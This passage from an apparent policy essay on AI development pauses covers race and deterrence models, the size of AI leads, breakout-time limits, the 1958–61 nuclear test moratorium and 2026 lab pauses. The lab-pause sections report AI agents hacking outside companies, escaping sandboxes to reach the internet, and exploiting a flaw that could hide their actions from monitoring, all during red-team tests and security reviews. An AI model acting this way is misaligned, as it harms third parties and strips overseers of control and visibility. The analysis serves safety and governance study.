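| 201 | 99% | 97% |

The bottom row applies to someone who thinks the first developer of superintelligence will rule the world, and who will therefore want nearly perfect inspections. Someone who thinks rivals will copy any new model within months is near the top. Sanctions help a lot in the middle rows and hardly at all at the bottom. They would also be hard to impose on the United States or China, since neither is likely to accept a treaty that lets others punish it.

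False alarms raise the one-third threshold. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant developer 10% of the time, and the pause then collapses, complying is worth only 2.8 and the threshold rises to 40%.

All these figures refer to catching a cheat before it has finished and copied its model.

### A model of the race itself

In the games above, developers either pause or continue. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much care developers take while they continue. It assumes that the first true AI will be enormously powerful, and that each team can finish sooner by skimping on safety.

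In their model, each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

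Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

*s* × *e* ÷ μ = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

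If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams or more enmity lowers *s*. A higher μ raises it, because teams have less reason to take risks when skill matters more than recklessness.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
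|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. A leader can be careful if its lead is big, but it drops nearly all precautions if it knows that a rival is close behind. A team that knows nothing about its position has to plan for an average case.

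Inspectors verifying a pause would learn how far along each rival laboratory is. If the agreement then broke down, the laboratories might race more recklessly than if they had never let the inspectors in. But Armstrong and colleagues recognise that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Verifying a pause requires knowing only whether a rival is training, so instruments that detected training without revealing anything about the quality of its models would avoid most of the difficulty.

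The results on information and the number of teams have exceptions. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and μ of 0.5, disaster is less likely when the teams know each other's capabilities (67%) than when each knows only its own (78%). Adding teams can also reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

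The model also leaves out time, although *Agreements Have a Clock* shows how an agreement can weaken as computing power grows. And it assumes that one team wins permanently. If rivals could soon copy or overtake the winner, coming second would be less bad. That would have much the same effect as lower enmity, which cuts the danger for five teams from 67% to 45% in the table above when everyone knows everything. So the length of a lead affects safety during a race as well as the temptation to break a pause.

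### How far ahead the leaders are

According to Amodei's November figures, the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* describes the American and allied lead in computing power as substantial but Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" on model intelligence. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), had come close enough to the American frontier to unsettle Silicon Valley.

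The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months on cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. This finding doesn't contradict Amodei's larger figure for Chinese models, some of which are open-weight, because it covers only one skill.

thezvi thinks that the American lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if the question is whether China would go on to push the frontier forward by itself. The distinction is important for a pause. A laboratory that follows can study what the leader has published and question its models, but one that has drawn level has to find the next improvements alone. Both men's estimates suit their policies, since a short lead supports Amodei's case against pausing without China and a long one supports thezvi's case that the United States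 has time to slow down.

These leads come from a race in which everyone is training at full speed. A secret project would probably be slower, because it would have fewer chips. Suppose it improved its models at a quarter of the normal pace and went undetected for nine months. It would gain the equivalent of two and a quarter months of normal progress. An American laboratory that began nine months ahead of China would extend its lead to a little over 11 months. A Chinese laboratory that began nine months behind would still be nearly seven months short of where the Americans had stopped.

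Cheating on this scale would matter most among the American companies, where a two-month gain could change who is first. To take the lead, a Chinese developer would have to progress faster or cheat for longer, or learn a lot from existing American models. But the calculation assumes a constant pace of progress, and AI research has been speeding up.

Bauschard rightly asks whether an advantage would outlast the next model release, and whether its owner could use it at scale before then. A company can earn money from a better model within weeks, but an army would need much longer than six months to turn one into better drones. Cyberattacks are the main military exception, because a model that finds software vulnerabilities is useful as soon as it is trained.

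### Does a short lead grow?

The strongest evidence that a lead might now be worth more than before comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data, interviewed about 15 employees, and found that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports these figures and adds that the models behind the speed-up were unreleased. Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October.

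METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. He cautions that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. He adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers.

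Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If a few pages of text could speed up a rival, the leader's advantage depends partly on secrets that an employee could take to a competitor.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, estimates how much the AI must be helping in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Since compute has not been growing faster, methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of improvement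 grows with the square root of labour, so this speedup would require four to nine times the labour. She settles on about ten times because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic's employees say that the best internal model makes them about 12 times as productive.

Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and people are bad at judging their own productivity. But her reasoning also shows why progress might not keep accelerating. By her reasoning, ten times the labour has only doubled the pace of progress, and doubling it again would take about five times as much labour as now, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. According to The Indian Express, employees reported half the present gain a few months earlier. If the gain kept doubling every four months, a fivefold increase would take about nine months. If it grew more slowly than the difficulty of finding new ideas, progress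 would slow down again.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further progress in the next 12 months, but quotes it as admitting that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. He thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. He also reports that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

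When progress speeds up, a lead of the same length can let its owner do more. If laboratory B follows the same path as laboratory A three months later, the lead stays at three months however fast both go, but three months now contain twice as much progress as before. If the pace rose to eight times the old one, A's three-month lead would equal two years of progress at the old pace.

This makes a secret run during a pause more valuable. Six months of hidden training at the doubled pace would produce as much progress as a year at the old pace. If the other developers then resumed, they would be six months behind a leader whose models were improving faster than theirs. They would still reach any given level of capability six months after the leader did, so the lead would be decisive only if the leader could do something irreversible in the meantime, such as disabling a rival's computers.

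Copying has the opposite effect. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic says Chinese laboratories are close to the frontier partly because of chip smuggling, the use of American chips in foreign data centres, and distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fake accounts to collect those answers. Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026, according to an estimate cited in the article. A country with so few chips of its own could hardly stay within a year of the frontier without relying heavily on foreign technology.

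Distillation requires access to the leader's model, so rivals could not distill a model that a developer trained secretly during a pause and never released. They would have to steal its parameters or rediscover its methods. But the developer could not openly sell the model either. A company would therefore make little money from cheating until the pause ended, though it could use the model to prepare the next one. An intelligence agency could use a secret model immediately. States therefore probably have more to gain from cheating than companies do, and their secret projects would also be the hardest to inspect.

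Published comparisons may understate the leading developer's lead, because they usually cover only released models. If the leader holds back its best model for four months longer than its rivals hold back theirs, its real lead is four months longer than it looks.

### Setting the limit by breakout time

Governments can reduce what a developer gains by continuing if they choose the limit well. In nuclear negotiations, breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb if it abandoned its promises. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's centrifuges and stock of enriched uranium so that breakout would take at least a year, which was meant to give other governments time to notice and respond.

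An AI pause could follow the same principle by setting its limit low enough that inspectors would have time to catch a developer that cheated before it built a dangerous model. A limit just below the dangerous level would leave inspectors very little time, particularly if better models speed up research.

Suppose that three steps separate a very cautious limit from a dangerous model. At full speed, the first step takes 12 months, the next takes six and the last takes three. A hidden project with fewer chips might take four times as long over each. If inspectors have a 5% chance of finding the project each month, their chance of finding it in time is:

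| Where the limit is set | Breakout time at full speed | Found in time | Breakout time at a quarter of the speed | Found in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps below danger | 21 months | 66% | 84 months | 99% |
| Two steps below | 9 months | 37% | 36 months | 84% |
| One step below | 3 months | 14% | 12 months | 46% |

With the original payoffs, inspectors need to catch one cheat in three. A limit two steps below danger would be just enough for that, even against a project running at full speed. If an undetected cheat would get 11 instead of 4, inspectors need to catch four in five, which they could do only by also keeping the project slow. Controlling chips and lowering the limit both make cheats easier to catch, so a government that does more of one can do less of the other.

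The other parties also need time to respond after they discover a project. If they took six months to agree on what to do, they would have to discover a nine-month project within its first three months to act before it ended, and their chance of discovering it that early would be only 14%.

Frontier AI is harder to plan for than uranium enrichment because a better model helps developers build the next one, whereas enriching half the uranium for a bomb doesn't speed up enriching the rest. Nobody knows how many steps remain before a dangerous model, so negotiators would want a training limit with a wide safety margin and the right to lower it if researchers found more efficient methods.

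Existing models restrict how low the limit can go. Governments could order companies to delete their strongest models, but Amodei points out, in the open-weight interview reported by The Decoder, that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A developer that broke the pause could start from the best open-weight model. If that model is only a few months behind the frontier, deleting the leading closed models would lengthen breakout time only by however long the developer needed to make up those few months of progress. Each open-weight release before a pause makes the pause harder to keep.

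### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

A country can also gain by ending a pause openly when its rivals aren't ready. In the autumn of 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in Geneva on banning nuclear tests, and by early November all three had stopped testing. They had made separate promises rather than signing a treaty, and no inspectors checked their test sites. At the end of 1959, President Dwight Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first.

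In July 1961, Khrushchev told his nuclear scientists to get ready to test. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. Over the next two months or so, it carried out more than 50 tests, including one of about 50 megatons, still the largest nuclear explosion in history.

The United States tested underground within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until 25 April 1962. This gave the Soviet Union almost eight months as the only one of the two testing large weapons in the atmosphere. President John F. Kennedy said in March 1962 that the Soviet Union had tested new designs and made substantial gains. He rejected another informal moratorium, partly because a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing indefinitely for tests that might never happen.

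The gain was real but didn't decide the Cold War. Khrushchev also showed strength during the Berlin crisis, though he lost goodwill abroad. The United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and it held a long series of tests in the Pacific in 1962. In 1963 both governments signed the partial test ban. In terms of the game, Khrushchev got a payoff above 3 for a few months, and then both sides went back to 1.

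The Soviet Union gained its advantage in nuclear testing from preparations it made while tests were paused, which broke no promise. Better detection would not have prevented this, because the Soviet Union announced its return to testing and other countries could detect the large explosions from far away. During an AI pause, a laboratory could likewise design its next model, collect data and write training code while using its chips to serve customers. If it then resumed training without warning, its lead would be the difference between its readiness and its rivals'.

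The difference in readiness might be smaller than in 1961. The United States needed months to organise ships, aircraft and instruments for atmospheric tests, whereas a cloud company could move its chips from serving customers to training in days or weeks. A laboratory that had laid off its training team or moved its researchers to other work would take longer. An agreement could require long notice before anyone resumed, as MIRI's draft treaty does, and it could also let inspectors see preparations. Those rules would reduce the difference in readiness, but they would not stop a government willing to break them openly.

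### How to measure the prize

Outsiders could learn a good deal about the gain from continuing even if no laboratory published its methods. An auditor with access to several frontier laboratories could record when each first reached certain scores on private tests, counting unreleased models, and publish only the gaps in months. If the gap between the leader and the runner-up grew from three months to six over a year, while both used AI heavily, leads would be compounding when measured in months as well as in capability. If the gap shrank to one month, copying and the movement of staff would be reducing the lead faster than the leader could extend it.

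METR could also repeat its study at OpenAI, Google and, if possible, a Chinese laboratory. Its estimate falls from about twice to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Other laboratories may have sped up less than Anthropic, in which case its lead is growing, or they may have kept their own faster models out of the public data. METR would need access to those models to find out which explanation is right.

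Anthropic bars the use of a new frontier model for capabilities research during the model's first 14 days. It could easily turn this rule into an experiment by extending the ban to three months for half of its research teams, chosen at random, and comparing how quickly each half improved training efficiency. If the teams with the new model made twice as much progress, a developer that broke a pause by continuing to use its best model for research would gain quickly on everyone else. If the two halves did about equally well, the employees' estimate of a twelvefold gain would be far too high, and inspectors could deter cheating with a much lower rate of detection.

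A laboratory could measure copying by giving two teams the same chips and asking both to match its latest model, but allowing only one team to query it. The difference in their times would show how much of a rival's progress depends on access to the model. If the team without access took two years and the other took four months, a developer that trained in secret and released nothing could expect to keep its lead for a long time. A pause would then need inspections good enough for the lower rows of the table.

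## What happened when laboratories stopped alone in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work without waiting for rivals to do the same. What they stopped, and for how long, gives some evidence of how much a leading developer thinks it loses by stopping while others continue.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for limiting catastrophic risks, sorted models by capability and required stronger protections at each level. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company had once committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place before reaching the next level. The promise had no time limit and did not depend on what anyone else did.

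On 24 February Anthropic (2026) published a new version of the policy without that promise. GovAI says the main justification was a collective action problem, since the danger from AI depends on what every frontier developer does. In the policy, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic warns that if one developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Careful developers would also lose the ability to do safety research, which needs frontier models.

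A board member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor. The phrase refers to Ulysses, who has his sailors bind him because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens once he hears them. Similarly, a pledge to pause is useful only if it holds when the company would rather continue. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers aspirational goals. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments.

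The revision is the year's best evidence of a strong incentive to continue, because Anthropic had built its reputation on caution and still gave up the promise. In its reasoning, Anthropic assumed that a pause would last long enough for rivals to overtake it and that those rivals would be less careful. Neither assumption rules out a pause of a few weeks, and Anthropic later paused twice for about that long.

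### The August pauses

OpenAI stopped first, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company immediately halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed the halted jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

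It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. That run was still on hold when the company announced these measures on 18 August. It cited the break-in and early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's risk framework.

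Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products. In mid-August, the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, according to a later article by Fortune (2026). That count doesn't show how large the experiments were, and AI agents now do much of the work of running them. But researchers use small experiments to find better training methods, so OpenAI could prepare for its next big run while that run was on hold, much as Soviet scientists prepared for new nuclear tests in 1961.

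In its announcement, OpenAI did not name any outsider who had checked that the training had stopped. It said only that it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed.

Anthropic said that week that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On 31 August it disclosed that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which a model attempts its tasks) for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called Anthropic the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause. In July, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic had found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces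 delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Anthropic's pause had lasted several weeks by the end of August, so it had probably begun before the company said it didn't need to slow down. Both statements can be true if the paused environments were a small part of its training. But a rival that relied on Anthropic's public remarks in mid-August would have thought Anthropic was training as usual.

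### OpenAI's September pause

In early September, Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that he was open to a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui (2026) in the 11 September article *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Nine days later, OpenAI stopped alone because one of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet.

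OpenAI's pause was the broadest of the year. The company suspended training, evaluation and much of its internal use of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its ability to shut models down. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

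OpenAI decided for itself when the work was good enough, and it did not announce the restart until 23 October. A rival that had stopped in September and was waiting for OpenAI to resume would have unknowingly lost another three weeks. In a coordinated pause, each party would have to learn of a restart within days.

Outside evaluators examined OpenAI's defences but not the pause itself. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. The two organisations had not verified the fixes when they reported on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Verifying the fixes would not have proved that nobody had trained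 a model on OpenAI's computers in late September.

On 28 September, during the pause, news came that OpenAI had also halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

Withholding a model costs a company sales but doesn't necessarily slow its research, because the company can still study the model and may use it internally. A freeze on releases can therefore keep the best public models from improving while the leader's private lead grows.

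### Anthropic's November delay

No incident prompted Anthropic's next pause. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. The company had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Freedom Bunker reports that the releases are on hold until Anthropic gets better at spotting misuse.

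Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were still moving, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Reassigning staff is a more convincing sign of a slowdown than a changed date, because it takes people away from the next model while they stay in their new jobs. An outsider with access to the company could also check it fairly easily.

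Amodei acknowledges in a note that smaller-scale research continued, which will recover part of the lost time. If training efficiency triples every year, it improves by about 13% in six weeks. A 100-day run that starts six weeks late then needs only 88 days, so it finishes 30 days late instead of 42. If the smaller experiments went badly, the company would lose the full six weeks.

The 14-day wait bars a new frontier model from working on improving its successors, but it does not stop any training. Amodei calls the wait experimental and says Anthropic may lengthen it. He argues that even a short delay keeps a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately.

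Anthropic's delay should be easier to confirm than OpenAI's pauses, since METR's evaluators are already working with Anthropic. If they can see its job schedules, they can tell whether a large pretraining run begins before January. They would find it harder to establish that Anthropic would otherwise have started in November. METR's published assessment measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, so it doesn't show when the company had planned to start.

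### What the pauses cost

Neither company has said how much its pauses cost. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and in November it spoke of a real competitive cost. OpenAI's two halts to reinforcement learning lasted a total of 25 days, about 7% of a year, and the first covered only some models.

OpenAI says its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. The Next Web reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for this. In the earlier example of reinforcement learning, inference took 73% of the chips' time. If the monitoring had to share those chips, it would add 20% of 73%, or about 15%, to the length of a run, so a 100-day run would take about 115 days. OpenAI would lose about as much time on each such run as it lost in the two-week pause, so over several runs the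 monitoring would delay it more than the pause did.

The pauses may also have cost less than it seems. Siddiqui reports that by 11 September, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company short of chips can use those freed from training to serve paying customers, although moving them takes some work. The revenue would help pay for a pause, but it would not make up for a lost lead.

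Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". That is fair for the domestic race, since six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But he thinks the Americans lead China by six to twelve months, and six weeks is only 12–23% of that.

### Rivals and rankings

Google is the clearest example of a rival that carried on. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", the development that worried Amodei. Google still released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on a coding index run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis.

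The evidence doesn't show that Google moved ahead because the others had paused. Most of the ability of a model released in October or November comes from earlier training, and one index of coding skill isn't an overall ranking. Anthropic's delay had barely begun when Neon appeared. If Anthropic's next model takes four to six months to train, as Fithian estimated for Astra, a run that starts in January will finish between May and July 2027. A comparison with rivals couldn't show how the delay affected Anthropic's position until then, and even that comparison would be uncertain, because nobody will know how good a model begun in November would have been.

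OpenAI still launched Astra in early September after its August pause. The model was already mostly finished, so the launch shows that a laboratory can stop some training for two weeks and still release a major product soon afterwards.

### How investors reacted

When Amodei called for slower development in September, The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* raised the question of how investors eager for profits would respond. Altman told Fortune at the time that 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment" to take OpenAI public, and postponed the listing until 2027. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing on 19 November and raised about $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record.

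Anthropic's shares sold for $83 in the offering and briefly fell below that price the following week. On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, they rose about 10% to $101.10, 22% above the offer price.

The rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. The Business Times described it as a rebound from the previous week's slide, and news about Anthropic's work on encryption came out the same day. The prospectus had also already mentioned the delay, so the share price may have reflected it before Amodei wrote about it. The offering is better evidence that the six-week delay didn't deter investors, because buyers could read about it in advance and still put up a record sum. They might react very differently to a year's delay, during which a rival could take Anthropic's customers.

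### The case for stopping alone

A laboratory can stop its own training without a new law or an antitrust waiver. Altman wrote on 14 September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. OpenAI now writes a safety case, an argument that the work will be safe, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. If the argument fails, the company can hold back the run without negotiating with anyone.

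Stopping also has benefits that don't depend on rivals. Anthropic's 18,000 repairs make its models harder to steal whatever Google does. During its September pause, OpenAI found that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool built into widely used web software. After OpenAI reported the flaw, Brotli's developers released corrected versions, which also protected many other companies.

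Some people inside the laboratories think the danger is serious enough to outweigh competition. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied that he and others there do worry about AI killing everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Altman said that same week that taking something like a 10% chance of killing everybody by 2030 was unacceptable.

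If Hubinger is right, Anthropic is helping to build something that its own staff think may well be catastrophic. People who believe that nobody should take part in such a project will want Anthropic to stop even if others carry on, but people who care only about the outcome will ask whether the danger would be lower without Anthropic. In February, Anthropic said it would be higher. The same reply applies to Coxon, who stopped alone by resigning, because Anthropic can hire a replacement who worries less.

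Stopping alone may also persuade others that a company is serious about slowing down. How persuasive it is depends on how likely an unserious company would be to do the same. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a laboratory is serious. If a serious laboratory would announce a six-week delay 80% of the time and an unserious one 40% of the time, for the publicity or because it was running late anyway, the announcement should raise the observer's estimate to about 67%. OpenAI's September pause is weaker evidence of seriousness, because almost any company would stop to repair its systems after a model had escaped from them.

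Amodei believes that AI companies copy each other's good practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top", and says this happens largely through recruitment. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in copying them. He concedes that being in the lead gives a company more of this influence but also speeds up the whole field.

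Events in 2026 partly support his theory. OpenAI quickly promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, but that is far easier than stopping a training run. Anthropic disclosed a pause two weeks after OpenAI did, but both had recently found their models breaking into other companies' systems, so each had its own reason to stop. Google also had a reason, since it reported on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, yet its releases continued through the autumn. Google may have slowed some internal work without saying so, but neither its own incident nor its rivals' example led to anything like Anthropic's freeze on new models.

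### Whether stopping alone only changes who leads

The usual objection to stopping alone is that other laboratories keep advancing the frontier. OpenAI wrote in September that technical work inside individual laboratories "will not be enough" and asked for shared standards on when to slow or stop.

None of the year's pauses tested this reply. A company with a lead of a few months can stop for 11 days, two weeks or even six weeks and stay ahead, although six weeks would be a risk if a rival were close behind. Both companies chose what to stop and when to resume, and presumably avoided pauses that they expected would lose them their position. Their survival therefore doesn't show that a laboratory could safely stop for a year.

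Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days, but Amodei wants the law to impose one of 60 to 90 days on the whole industry, roughly four to six times as long. Global News attributes the difference to pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors. Some of it may instead reflect that Anthropic is still trying out the rule and might start with a short wait in any case. If Anthropic lengthens its wait to 60 days while its rivals have none, competition will have mattered less than the difference suggests.
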